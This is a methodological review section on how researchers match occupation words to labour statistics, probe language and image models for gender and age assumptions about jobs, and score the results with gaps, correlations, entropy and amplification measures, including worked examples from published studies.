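### Where matches go wrong

Some words cover many jobs. Stewart and Mihalcea used income, female share and median age to test translation services, and published their matches in an appendix. Their main text gives "General and operations managers" as the match for "boss". The appendix instead lists 30 categories, which include funeral home managers and postmasters but not chief executives. The resulting female share is 42.43%, about the same as for all American managers, so the study in effect treats "boss" as another word for "manager".

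Keyword matching can include jobs that merely share a word. One of the lists for "analyst" in the same appendix includes "News analysts, reporters, and journalists", although "journalist" has its own row with the same category. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), a study of 22 models that answer questions about images, also counts news reporters as analysts. This has little effect, because the news category had only 86,000 people in 2025. The study's match for "attendant" has a larger effect, because it merges flight attendants with parking, cafeteria and other attendants, which gives a female share of 43.9%. Flight attendants alone were 74.1% women in 2025.

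The figures for one word can also describe different groups of people. Stewart and Mihalcea's appendix lists categories for each word under two government sources. For "laborer", one list contains construction laborers and people who move freight by hand, and the other contains only the freight movers. The female share of 11.79% looks like a mixture of the two groups, since women were 4.5% of construction laborers and 24.2% of freight movers in the image study's figures. The median age of 35.0 seems to describe the freight movers alone. The median age of 23.8 for "entertainer" probably belongs to its other match, "Other entertainment attendants and related workers", which includes amusement park staff.

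Words with no category of their own need a stand-in. The image study used the 40 WinoBias occupations, and its researchers flagged three as ambiguous:

- For "sheriff" they used police officers and their supervisors (13.9% women), which is close to what a sheriff does.
- For "supervisor" they added up the categories for first-line supervisors, from prisons to shops (38.6%).
- For "laborer" they used everyone who works in farming, construction, manufacturing, transport and utilities (22.6%). These are industries, not occupations, so an accountant at a car factory counts as a laborer.

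The last figure is nearly twice Stewart and Mihalcea's 11.79% for the same word. The years and sources differ too, but most of the difference probably comes from the matching.

Sometimes the only single category that covers a word is too broad. Gadhia and colleagues matched "scientist" to the whole group of life, physical and social science occupations, which was 49.4% women in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics table, about 30% of this group are technicians and research assistants, whom few would call scientists, and the group also includes psychologists and urban planners. Five categories of natural scientist are large enough to have a published female share, ranging from 31.1% for chemists and materials scientists to 55.6% for medical scientists. Women make up 44% of the five combined. The Bureau publishes no share for physicists and astronomers because there are only 24,000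 of them.

### Who is a "cleaner"?

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) had four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion each produce 100 pictures of people in each of 20 occupations. They compared the percentage of women in the pictures with the Bureau's figures for 2023.

Their prompt word "cleaner" fits two official categories. They give women's share as about 29% for "Janitors and building cleaners" and about 89% for "Maids and housekeeping cleaners", and use a weighted average of 46%. They don't state the weights, but solving 29*w* + 89(1 − *w*) = 46 gives janitors a weight *w* of about 0.72.

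The workforce has a different mix, with 2,341,000 janitors and 1,392,000 maids in 2025, or about 63 to 37. The 29% for women among janitors also looks too low, because the image study lists 38.7% from the same 2023 table, and the 2025 share is 36.2%. Using only 2025 figures, women are about 55% of the two categories together.

The table shows how the gap changes with the reference. One column uses results from the Stable Diffusion versions, which depicted 8–20% of cleaners as women. The other uses a hypothetical model that depicts half of them as women.

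| Reference for "cleaner" | Female share | Gap, Stable Diffusion (8–20% women) | Gap, invented model (50% women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janitors only (Gupta and Brown's figure) | 29% | −9 to −21 points | +21 points |
| Gupta and Brown's average | 46% | −26 to −38 points | +4 points |
| Both categories, 2025 employment | 55% | −35 to −47 points | −5 points |
| Maids only (Gupta and Brown's figure) | 89% | −69 to −81 points | −39 points |

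As Gupta and Brown point out, Stable Diffusion shows too few women under every reference, but the shortfall ranges from 9 to 81 points. For the invented model, the match also determines whether women are over- or underrepresented. Gupta and Brown warn that the 46% reference needs caution because people picture different jobs when they read "cleaner". They still count cleaners among their ten historically female occupations, although women make up less than half of the reference.

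The researchers in the image study matched "cleaner" only to maids, 88.4% of whom are women. Their models tended to associate the word with men, so they called it the most noteworthy outlier. If they had matched it to janitors instead, the models would have agreed with the statistics. They did reconsider "attendant", which the models associated with women, and noted that counting only flight attendants would make it a mostly female job. Rethinking a match after seeing the results is risky, because a researcher may do it only for the words that look wrong.

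### Merging categories

When a word covers several categories, the combined female share is the number of women in all of them divided by the number of workers:

combined share = (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*p*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

Here *n* is the number of people employed in a category, in thousands, and *p* is its female share. For cleaners in 2025, this gives (2,341 × 36.2 + 1,392 × 86.4) / 3,733 = 54.9%. A simple average of the two shares would be 61.3%, because it gives the smaller category too much influence.

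The formula assumes that the word refers to each category in proportion to the number of workers in it. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't show whether a particular model interprets "cleaner" as someone who cleans offices or homes.

Merging categories also requires the share of women in each one, and small categories don't have a published share. For example, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* matches "designer" to graphic, interior, floral and other designers combined, but the share for floral designers is missing because there were only 49,000 of them in 2025. Women make up 54.6% of the other three categories combined. Including floral designers would bring the total to 51.4% if they were all men and 57.3% if they were all women. Reporting this range is more honest than leaving floral designers out without saying so.

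The median age of two combined categories can't be calculated from each category's median and size, which show only that it lies somewhere between the two medians. For example, if one category has three workers aged 38, 40 and 42, and another has three aged 58, 60 and 62, the medians are 40 and 60, and the median of all six workers is 50. If the ages were instead 38, 40 and 64 in one category and 59, 60 and 62 in the other, the medians would still be 40 and 60, but the median of all six would be 59.5.

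For age, the Bureau publishes the number of workers in each age band for each occupation, so a researcher can add up the bands and estimate the median from the totals. Otherwise the researcher needs the survey's individual records.

Stewart and Mihalcea's appendix lists a female share and an income but no median age for ten words: "analyst", "banker", "boss", "counselor", "director", "engineer", "mechanic", "scientist", "teacher" and "writer". Each of these words merges several categories. Their income figures, such as $77,496 for "boss", are presumably averages of the categories' medians, not medians for the combined groups.

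An analysis that needs all three figures would lose these ten words. The words left would mostly be specific jobs such as "plumber" and "baker", so the results might not hold for broader ones such as "engineer". Stewart and Mihalcea write that they left missing data out, but words with missing figures seem to have stayed in their regression. Only 29 words in the appendix have all three figures, and each word supplies at most 270 translations of same-gender sentences (30 in each of three languages, from three services). Those 29 words would give at most 7,830 observations, but the regression has 11,070, which is exactly what the 41 words with at least one figure would supply.

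### What matching errors do to the results

Random errors in the reference female shares weaken the correlation between those shares and a model's associations. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(*V* / (*V* + *E*)), where *V* is the variance of the true female shares across occupations and *E* is the variance of the errors.

For example, the female shares of the 40 words in the image study have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 26 points. If a model's associations have a true correlation of 0.80 with the shares, random errors in the shares with a standard deviation of 10 points would lower the measured correlation to about 0.75, and errors of 20 points would lower it to about 0.63. Two studies of the same model could therefore report quite different correlations just because one team matched its words more carefully.

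Random errors in the reference shares increase the average gap between model and reference when a study ignores whether each gap is positive or negative. If those errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that reproduced every true share would still show an average gap of about 8 points. The same errors can make a model look less closely tied to the workforce on one measure and more biased on another.

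Systematic errors push the results in one direction. Broad groups often cause them because their gender shares tend to be closer to an even split. Gadhia and colleagues used broad groups for "scientist", "engineer" and "teacher". In the 2025 figures, women made up 19.3% of the engineering group, which includes architects, but 17% of the engineers with published shares. The education group includes professors, whom the study also tests under a separate word. Women made up 74.4% of that group, but about 78% of schoolteachers alone.

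These errors are only a few points each (about 5 for "scientist"), but all three move the reference towards 50%. A model that gave the correct percentages of women among engineers and schoolteachers would therefore seem to exaggerate the skew in both jobs, and a study could report this as amplification.

Systematic matching errors can also strengthen a correlation. A researcher who pictures a woman when reading "cleaner" may choose the category for maids, and a model that has learned the same stereotype will then appear to match the statistics.

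### Automatic matching

Researchers can match 40 words by hand, but they need software if they test thousands of job titles or have a model generate the jobs, as Kirk and colleagues did with GPT-2. Statisticians and health researchers also have to match survey answers to official categories, a task they call occupational coding.

Even experts find it hard to match jobs to official categories. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that trained coders agree with each other 44–89% of the time, depending on the study. Existing software picks the same detailed code as the experts in 46–79% of cases when the test data resembles its training data. On other data sets, three of these tools matched the experts in only 17–26% of cases.

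Embeddings can automate this matching. In *The Resume Paradox*, Minot, Maier and colleagues (2023) matched job titles from millions of American résumés to the SOC's detailed occupations. They made embeddings for each occupation from the example titles in the classification, then used these to find the matching occupation for each résumé title. This method needs no hand-labelled data, but it may bring into the benchmark some of the gender bias that researchers want to measure.

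Another way is to ask a language model for the code, which works badly if the model has to rely on memory. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, six frontier models gave invented or wrong codes for 80–100% of titles. Results were accurate when the prompt included the full list of occupations, or when software first retrieved likely candidates. The researchers found both methods too expensive for their hundreds of millions of titles, so they classified the job sites' own categories instead. A bias study with a few hundred job words can afford to include the full list.

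*Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) describes a safeguard that uses fewer resources. A model proposes a code from the job title and company name, and a second step checks the code against the official list. This catches codes that don't exist or that come from an older version of the classification. A valid code for the wrong job would still pass.

Langezaal and colleagues retrieved entries from the classification's index and had a language model choose among them. On 36,062 job descriptions from a health study, the model's choice matched the experts' detailed code 42.6% of the time, while human coders agreed with one another 51–56% of the time. But estimates of workers' exposure to hazards based on the model's codes were 89.9–98.6% accurate, presumably because many of the wrong codes were for similar jobs with similar hazards.

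In bias tests, the error from assigning a job to the wrong category depends on how much the two categories differ in their share of women. Confusing civil engineers (21.8% women) with industrial engineers (23.3%) shifts the reference figure by only 1.5 points, but confusing pilots with flight attendants shifts it by 67.

### "Autor" and "Autorin"

*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 German study by Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, shows that gender can affect the matching. It tested whether software suggests the same official codes for the masculine and feminine forms of a job title, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" for an author.

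The job titles came from a 2019 telephone survey of 1,415 adults in Germany. Professional coders had already assigned the answers to the detailed categories of the KldB, the German occupational classification. The researchers found 39 titles that appeared in both forms and ran all 78 words through five embedding models, one each from OpenAI, Google, IBM and Alibaba, plus MiniLM, which was made by academic researchers. For each word, they took the five KldB categories with the closest embeddings. They repeated this with seven versions of the official text, which used the categories' descriptions, tasks and example titles alone or in combination.

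Between 54% and 82% of the pairs of masculine and feminine job titles had at least one different code among the five suggestions, depending on the model and the text. For example, the top suggestion was the same for "Autor" and "Autorin", the German words for a male and a female author, but three of the five differed. "Autor" led to composer and publishing manager, while "Autorin" led to editor and notary. Adding more official text did not reliably reduce the differences.

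This measure is strict, because a pair counts as different even if only the fifth suggestion changes. Kononykhina and colleagues therefore also checked how often the five suggestions included the professional coders' answer. OpenAI's model included it most often, in about 62% of cases, and did better with feminine titles in five of the seven versions, with the largest gap at 72% for feminine titles and 54% for masculine ones. IBM's model included it about 51% of the time and was mostly balanced, though in one version it did so for 64% of masculine titles and 49% of feminine ones. The other three models included it about half the time, and their gaps between feminine and masculine titles were below 10 points and changed direction between versions.

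The evidence that the two forms lead to different suggestions is strong, but the evidence that one gender gets worse codes is weak. With 39 pairs, the 18-point difference for OpenAI's model is only seven titles, and it is the largest difference among 35 combinations of model and text. The study also tested only lists of suggestions, not a chat model that chooses one final code, and a person picking from the list might correct many of the errors.

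The problem still matters when researchers use automatic coding to test German models. A model might write stories in which the women are "Autorinnen" and the men "Autoren". If the software codes the women as editors and the men as writers, the researcher will compare them with the female shares of two different occupations, and the model will appear to give women and men different jobs. A simple precaution is to convert every title to the same form before coding it. Kononykhina and colleagues suggest neutral titles such as "Lehrkraft" for a teacher, but they did not test how well the models handle them.

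### How to make matches others can check

Researchers can help readers most by publishing the full table of matches, with every category matched to each word and the figures used. Readers can see most of the problems in this section only because the researchers published their tables. Gadhia and colleagues also mark which matches are stand-ins, such as the one for "entrepreneur", and which are broad groups. Adding the employment figures behind any merged share would let readers recalculate it.

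Two people should match the words independently, using the classification's definitions and without seeing the model's output. Trained coders often disagree, so a single person's matches are only one reasonable reading. The words the two people disagree on are the ones to examine, and the rate of disagreement gives a rough idea of how much matching error to expect.

Researchers can avoid some matching problems by choosing words carefully. "Janitor" has a clearer match than "cleaner", and "flight attendant" than "attendant". But people ask chatbots about cleaners and bosses, and a test limited to words with clear matches can't measure how a model treats them.

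For the ambiguous words that remain, researchers can rerun the analysis with each plausible match, whether the narrowest category, the merged one or the broad group. If a model shows too few female cleaners under all of them, as Stable Diffusion does, the finding doesn't depend on which match they choose. If the gap changes sign between matches, they should report both results and draw no conclusion about that word.

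## How researchers draw out a model's assumptions about occupations

Once researchers have an official figure for each occupation word, they use six main kinds of probe to get a figure from the model to compare it with.

| Probe | Example of what goes in | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | The stored numbers for "nurse", "she" and "he" | Whether "nurse" is closer to "she" or to "he" |
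| Fixed sentence | "The carpenter said that ..." | The probability of "she" and of "he" as the next word |
| Ambiguous pronoun | "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late." Who was late? | The occupation the model picks |
| Free text | "Write a short story about a plumber." | The gender of the main character |
| Translation | Translate from Spanish: "La ingeniera llamó a su esposa." | Whether the female engineer phones "her wife" or "his wife" |
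| Direct question or hiring choice | "Who is more qualified to be a pilot, Andrew or Shirley?" | The name the model picks |

### Stating the gender or leaving it out

Researchers can leave a worker's gender out of a prompt to see which gender the model assumes, then compare the result with the share of women in that job. They can also state the gender to see whether the model treats a woman and a man in the same job differently. For example, they might ask what a female carpenter earns and what a male carpenter earns, then compare each answer with the median earnings for carpenters of that sex.

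A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. It might make half of its carpenters women but assign them lower incomes than the men. Or it might make every carpenter a man unless the prompt specifies a woman, but then describe male and female carpenters the same way.

In an unstated-gender test, the model may give women and men different backgrounds, which can distort comparisons between them. In the OLMo 3 stories, Gadhia and colleagues found that mentioning a university education in the prompt doubled the odds of a female character and made the stories more positive by about half a standard deviation. Unless researchers adjust for education, as this team did, women may seem to get more positive stories only because more of them went to university. In a stated-gender test, researchers assign the gender themselves, so they can give women and men the same backgrounds.

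### Positions in an embedding space

Researchers can treat the list of numbers in a word embedding as a point in space. They average the points for words such as "she" and "woman", do the same for "he" and "man", and take the direction from the male average to the female one. The position of a job word *w* along this direction *d* is

position = (*w* · *d*) / (|*w*| |*d*|)

A positive result means the word leans towards the female side. Researchers have also applied an age line, made with "old" and "young" words instead, to GPT-2 (see the section on age).

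Researchers can only check whether jobs with more women have higher positions, because a position of 0.1 for nurses doesn't mean that any particular share of nurses are women. The positions also depend on which female and male words the researchers choose, a weakness that *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) lists in its review of bias measures.

An occupation's position on the age line may not show how old its workers are, because embeddings reflect which words appear together. "Caregiver" may be close to "elderly" because caregivers look after elderly people, and "nanny" close to "young" because nannies look after children.

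Results from embedding tests may also correlate only weakly with a model's behaviour on actual tasks. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) cite research showing this in *How Far Can Bias Go?* and therefore measured bias in generated text instead.

### The probability of "he" or "she"

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and researchers can read these probabilities directly. If a model gives "she" a probability of 12% after "The carpenter said that" and "he" 48%, "she" gets 12 / (12 + 48) = 20% of the two pronouns' combined probability. This test takes little computation and needs no labelling, but companies often don't let outsiders see all the probabilities.

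These tests have been criticised because a sentence can favour one pronoun even when it doesn't mention a job. AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) describes an audit of 28 models using sentences whose words had almost no statistical link to either gender. Most models were much more likely to produce "We appreciate that he's here" than the version with "she". For a sentence about planning adventurous vacations, they preferred "she". The 20% for the carpenter could therefore come partly from the words "said that". Researchers can check this by replacing "carpenter" with "person" and comparing the probabilities.

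Small changes in wording can also change how much bias a study measures. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, edited the sentence templates of earlier studies without changing their meaning. Depending on the task and the edit, the measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%.

Singular "they" also complicates pronoun counts. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) had models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" and counted the pronouns, including newer ones such as "xe". Their count excluded "they" because most models use it so often that it would have dominated the results. But if a model uses "they" 70% of the time, "he" 24% and "she" 6%, excluding "they" gives a female share of 20%, which describes less than a third of the model's output.

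### Ambiguous pronouns

For *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), Kotek, Dockum and Sun wrote 15 sentences like the one about the late nurse. Each has one person in a stereotypically male job, one in a stereotypically female job, and a pronoun that could refer to either. They avoided the WinoBias sentences because they suspected the models had seen them in training.

Each sentence has four versions, covering both orders of the two jobs and both pronouns. This separates stereotypes from other tendencies. A model that always picks the person mentioned first would choose the doctor in half the versions, whatever the pronoun. A model that associates lateness with nurses would always choose the nurse. Only a model that relies on gender would choose the nurse for "she" and the doctor for "he" in both word orders.

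Kotek and her co-authors ran the 60 sentences three times on each of four chatbots. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". The models mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous only 5% of the time. When the researchers added names that removed the ambiguity, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models were right 97–99% of the time. So the models could follow the grammar, but relied on stereotypes when it left the answer open.

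The team also compared the choices with two references using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. For "he", the correlation was 0.67 with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems and 0.50 with the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. For "she", it was 0.49 and 0.46. The models' choices therefore seem to match people's beliefs more closely than the actual workforce, but the evidence comes almost entirely from "he", because the 0.03 difference for "she" means little with about 30 jobs.

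A probe that has a model choose which of two occupations a pronoun refers to can't show what percentage of women the model assumes for either one. If a model picks the nurse over the doctor for "she", it may link nurses strongly with women, or doctors strongly with men. Kotek and colleagues published their test sentences, so these may be in the training data of newer models.

### Stories, biographies and résumés

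Free text is closest to how people use chatbots, and it can include details such as age and pay that a pronoun test can't. But researchers have to label each text before they can count anything.

The simplest method is to search a model's texts for gendered words. Thaler and colleagues searched more than three million texts about 220 occupations, written by three versions of OLMo, a predecessor of OLMo 3. They counted a text as female or male only if all its gendered words were of one gender, and discarded the rest.

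This rule removes some kinds of story more often than others. The list of male words includes "father" and "husband", so a story about a female carpenter who learned the trade from her father counts as mixed and is removed. Suppose a model writes 100 carpenter stories, 10 of them about women. If half of the women's stories mention a man and a fifth of the men's stories mention a woman, the rule leaves 5 stories about women and 72 about men, which lowers the share about women from 10% to 6.5%.

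First-person texts cause a similar loss. One prompt in the OLMo study instructed the model to imagine being a plumber, for example, and write a profile of itself. "My name is Maria and I fix pipes" contains no word on the lists, so it would be discarded. The same problem affects the 15.9% of stated-gender OLMo 3 stories that had no gendered pronouns. Résumés rarely use pronouns, so the name may be the only clue to gender.

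Gadhia and colleagues therefore used Flan-T5, the classifier from the first section's example, which could also draw on names and descriptions. It chose the stated gender in 90.5% of stories, the other gender in 5.5% and "neither" in the rest.

Leaving out the stories labelled "neither", about 5.7% of the labels are wrong. If errors are equally common for women and men, the measured share of women is

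measured share = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

where *p* is the true share and *e* is the error rate. A model whose carpenters were 3.1% women, exactly like the American workforce, would appear to have 8.5%. At the other end, a true share of 95% would appear as 90%. The errors pull every result towards an even split, so they hide some of the skew in strongly male or female jobs.

Researchers can correct the result by solving the formula for *p*, but one average error rate may not apply to every job. For a measured share of 95%, the correction gives slightly more than 100%, which is impossible. Measuring the error separately for each occupation would be better. The 5.5% may also include stories in which OLMo 3 ignored the requested gender and the classifier was right. Having people read a sample of the stories would show whether it does.

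### Translation

Stewart and Mihalcea test translation services with sentences such as "La ingeniera llamó a su esposa", where the English translation can show that the engineer is a woman only by using "her wife". A request for a story has no single correct response, but each of these sentences has a correct translation, so a researcher can count mistakes without choosing a reference.

A mistake in this test may have nothing to do with the job. When a system writes "his wife" about an engineer, it may be assuming that engineers are men or that wives have husbands. To tell which, researchers need to test the same sentence with many different jobs, and with a husband in place of the wife. Even then, the test only works for sentences that need a gendered pronoun in English.

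Translating from English into Spanish can show which gender a system assumes when none is stated, because it has to choose between "el ingeniero" and "la ingeniera" for "the engineer". Gadhia and colleagues point to recent research that compares such choices with both stereotypes and the real workforce.

### Direct questions and hiring choices

In *Hire Me or Not?* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented a hiring choice through several rounds of questions. They took 62 occupations from O*NET, an American database of the skills, knowledge and abilities that jobs require. Each test included a man and a woman, such as Andrew and Shirley, and described them only as neighbours.

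1. The model said whether each person had each of 15 attributes that the job requires, such as knowledge of mathematics.
2. Given the attributes it had just assigned, it said whether each person was qualified for the job.
3. It said who was more qualified, with the options Andrew, Shirley and "unknown".
4. It said who held the job, with "both" and "neither" added to the options.

The model's earlier answers provide a check on its later ones. If it has said that neither person is qualified but still picks Andrew, its own assessment can't explain the choice. Zhang and his co-authors counted these unexplained choices and subtracted the men's rate from the women's, so a positive difference favours women. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the difference was −0.66 for pilots and +0.84 for politicians. For GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, it was +0.20 for pilots, and it favoured women in every job where it was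 at least 0.2 in either direction.

The models gave neutral answers far more often after the options changed. GPT-3.5-turbo almost never answered "unknown" in the third round, but it answered "neither" 82% of the time in the fourth. GPT-4o-mini gave a neutral answer about 9% of the time in the third round and 76% in the fourth. The researchers treat this shift as a sign of less bias, though they wonder whether GPT-3.5-turbo was picking people at random. The question also changed along with the options. "Who is more qualified?" asks for a comparison, while "Who was a pilot?" asks for a fact that the prompt doesn't contain, so "neither" or "unknown" is a more natural reply to the second question. The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from the extra options alone.

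### How much wording and sampling matter

Thaler and colleagues used 23 prompts for each job and four settings for how the model picks its words. Some prompts were neutral, and others described a competent or incompetent worker. The type of prompt and the settings together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. This seems to contradict the studies in which small changes made a large difference.

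The 3% is small partly because most of the variation in the share of women is between jobs such as nurse and carpenter. Suppose the shares have a standard deviation of 26 points across jobs, as the official shares of the 40 WinoBias jobs do. If half the prompts raised every job's share by 4 points and the other half lowered it by 4, prompt type would explain 4² / (26² + 4²) = 2.3% of the variance. The two halves would still differ by 8 points, which is enough to change the sign of many gaps. A low percentage therefore shows that the ranking of jobs is stable, but the figure for each job may still change with the prompt.

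The range of temperatures tested also matters. Temperature works by raising each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives "she" 60% and "he" 40% at a temperature of 1, "she" gets about 64% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.2. The OLMo study tried temperatures of 1 and 0.7, where the effect is small. Gadhia and colleagues tested four temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and found that the odds of a female character fell by 29% for each standard deviation increase in temperature. At that rate, a job whose characters were 50% women at 0.2 would have about 28% at 1.

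That figure is an average over all jobs. Low temperatures exaggerate whichever gender a model favours, so a higher temperature should reduce the share of women among nurses and raise it among carpenters. The average probably fell because OLMo 3 favours women in most of the jobs tested. A study run at a low temperature can therefore report amplification that comes partly from the temperature.

Some of the instability that researchers attribute to wording is chance. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), the outcome changed in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings, and in 6.3% when an identical prompt was sent three times. Each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points across five wordings, but the ranking of the eight models stayed mostly the same. Stronger models may be less sensitive to wording, as GPT-4 was the least sensitive in *SPAGBias* (2026), which measures whether models link places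 with women or men.

Changing the answer format can change measured bias more than rewording the question. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three small models the same questions in multiple-choice, rating-scale and open-ended formats. Mistral 7B was the most biased in multiple choice and the least biased in open answers, so a ranking from one format may not hold in another. The questions covered gender stereotypes in general, and larger models might behave differently.

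Base models and assistants usually need different prompt formats, which makes them harder to compare. Thaler and colleagues gave their base model unfinished sentences such as "The nurse works" and asked the tuned versions to describe a person, so some of the difference between the models may come from the prompts.

### Why asking differs from watching

A direct question about gender makes the subject of the test obvious. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) compared prompts asking for the "word" that comes to mind with prompts asking for the "gendered pronoun". Mentioning gender or adding an instruction made six open models use "they" more and "he" less. They tested physical traits such as long hair, not jobs, but when they made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores shifted and sometimes reversed. They suggest that models may have learned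 from their training data how people expect them to answer such questions, which doesn't require a model to know it is being tested.

Prompts that ask for stories can also mention gender. The OLMo 3 prompt told the model to fill in missing details and gave gender as an example. This may have reduced the number of men in the stories, and testing the prompt without the word "gender" would show by how much.

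Direct questions also make it easier for a model to avoid answering. When Merzlyakova and her co-authors removed the answer options, the models more often gave no definite answer, which lowered their bias scores. Refusals can depend on small details of the question. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, GPT-6 Luna refused to rate the intelligence of a place's residents 10% of the time with the original rating scale and 61% with the scale reversed. A score that leaves out refusals can therefore cover different cases each time the question changes.

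Models don't reliably explain their own choices, so researchers need to observe the choices directly. After each answer, Kotek and colleagues asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person. Three of the four models mostly agreed that it could, although they had rarely mentioned this before being asked. One model explained its choices by saying that the pronoun refers to the closest noun. It gave this reason both for picking the professor when the pronoun was "he" and for picking the teaching assistant when it was "she", in otherwise identical sentences.

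Finally, asking a model for a percentage and asking it for a story can give different results. Asked what share of American registered nurses are women, a model might correctly answer 87%. Asked 100 times for a story about a nurse, it might write about a woman every time, because a woman is the most likely choice in each story. Researchers would then find no gap in the model's estimate but a gap of 13 percentage points in its stories.

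## Scoring a model against the statistics

A probe produces one percentage per occupation, such as 99% women among a model's nurses and 5% among its carpenters. A study may cover 40 or 200 occupations, so researchers condense the percentages into a score. They use several different scores, and two of them can support opposite conclusions about the same model.

The table below shows an invented model next to real workforce figures, which come from the appendix to Stewart and Mihalcea's study.

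| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Women in the model's output | Gap | Workforce's distance from 50% | Model's distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 86.7% | 99% | +12.3 | 36.7 | 49 |
| Judge | 49.3% | 70% | +20.7 | 0.7 | 20 |
| Lawyer | 37.5% | 60% | +22.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Farmer | 12.1% | 25% | +12.9 | 37.9 | 25 |
| Carpenter | 1.9% | 5% | +3.1 | 48.1 | 45 |
| Mean | 37.5% | 51.8% | +14.3 | 27.2 | 29.8 |

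### Gaps and distances

The mean gap is the average gap over all *N* occupations, where *m* is the model's percentage of women and *w* is the reference percentage:

mean gap = ((*m*₁ − *w*₁) + (*m*₂ − *w*₂) + … + (*m*ₙ − *w*ₙ)) / *N*

For the invented model it is +14.3 points, so the model depicts a larger share of women than the workforce has. Some researchers use the male share instead, including Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, so their score of −0.19 for GPT-4o means about 19 points too many women.

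Positive and negative gaps cancel out in a mean. If a model overstated the share of women among nurses by 10 points and understated it among farmers by 10, its mean gap would be zero, although it exaggerated both stereotypes. Averaging the absolute gaps avoids this. Every gap in the table is positive, so both averages are 14.3.

Total variation distance does the same job for any number of categories. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over genders *g*, it is

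distance = ½ × Σ |*P*(*g*) − *Q*(*g*)|

The sum is halved because each extra person in one category is missing from another, so the sum counts every difference twice. With only women and men, the distance equals the size of the gap, but a third category can make it larger. In the earlier example of 100 nurse stories, with 80 women, 10 men and 10 people of neither or no stated gender, the gap from the workforce's 87.3% women is −7.3 points. The distance is ½ × (7.3 + 2.7 + 10) = 10 points, because it also counts the third group, which the statistics don't include.

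Thaler and colleagues measure stereotyping by the mean distance from parity, which with two genders is how far the share of women lies from 50% on average. This distance is 29.8 points for the invented model and 27.2 for the workforce, so by this score the model sorts women and men into different jobs slightly more than the American labour market does. The model's mean signed gap from parity is only +1.8 points, because the surplus of women among nurses, judges and lawyers offsets the shortage among farmers and carpenters.

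A distance doesn't show direction, so 25% women and 75% women get the same score. Thaler and colleagues' version counts gendered words instead of people, so a story that uses "she" twenty times weighs ten times as much as one that uses it twice.

A related score measures how varied the people in one occupation are. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, an audit of 1.5 million fictional workers written by four models, used Shannon entropy:

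entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of women as a fraction. Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone has the same gender. Its average over the five jobs is 0.61 for the invented model and 0.64 for the workforce, so the model's jobs are slightly more segregated by this measure, as they are by distance from parity.

### Correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the model's shares follow the workforce's along a straight line:

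*r* = Σ(*m* − *m̄*)(*w* − *w̄*) / √(Σ(*m* − *m̄*)² × Σ(*w* − *w̄*)²)

The bars mark averages over the occupations. For the five jobs, *r* is about 0.98.

Kendall's τ uses only the order of the occupations. It is the number of pairs of occupations that the model ranks correctly minus the number it ranks the wrong way round, divided by the total number of pairs. The invented model ranks all ten pairs correctly, so its τ is 1.

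Neither measure shows whether a model's shares are too high or too low overall. A model that halved women's share of every occupation would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with the workforce statistics. This problem arose in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), where GPT-5 and two other systems translated job words from Basque, which doesn't mark gender, into Spanish. Their choices correlated with Basque labour statistics at above 0.4, the best results in the study, but a second score showed that every system favoured masculine forms.

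The mean gap has the opposite weakness. If the invented model's figures for judges and farmers were swapped, so that women were 25% of its judges and 70% of its farmers, the mean gap would still be +14.3, because the same five numbers go into the average. The correlation would fall to 0.65.

### Amplification

In the strict sense, amplification compares a model's skew with the skew in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the original formula for programs that label pictures. Women were about two-thirds of the people cooking in their training pictures and 84% in the program's labels. For each activity (here, each occupation), the formula takes the gender with the majority in the reference and measures how much its share grows:

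amplification = mean of (model's share of the majority gender − reference share of that gender)

With the workforce as the reference, the invented model scores +12.3 for nurses. Men are the majority in the other four occupations, and the model's share of men is lower than the workforce's in each, so the scores are −20.7, −22.5, −12.9 and −3.1. The mean is −9.4, so on average the model weakens the existing skew.

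Thaler and colleagues use a simpler formula, subtracting the percentage of women in the training text from the percentage in the model's output and calling a positive result amplification. Applied to the workforce figures, this gives +14.3, which counts as amplification, whereas the other formula gives the opposite result for the same ten percentages. Thaler and colleagues also use the term inconsistently, since they describe their base model as amplifying gender bias even though its output had a lower percentage of women than its training text.

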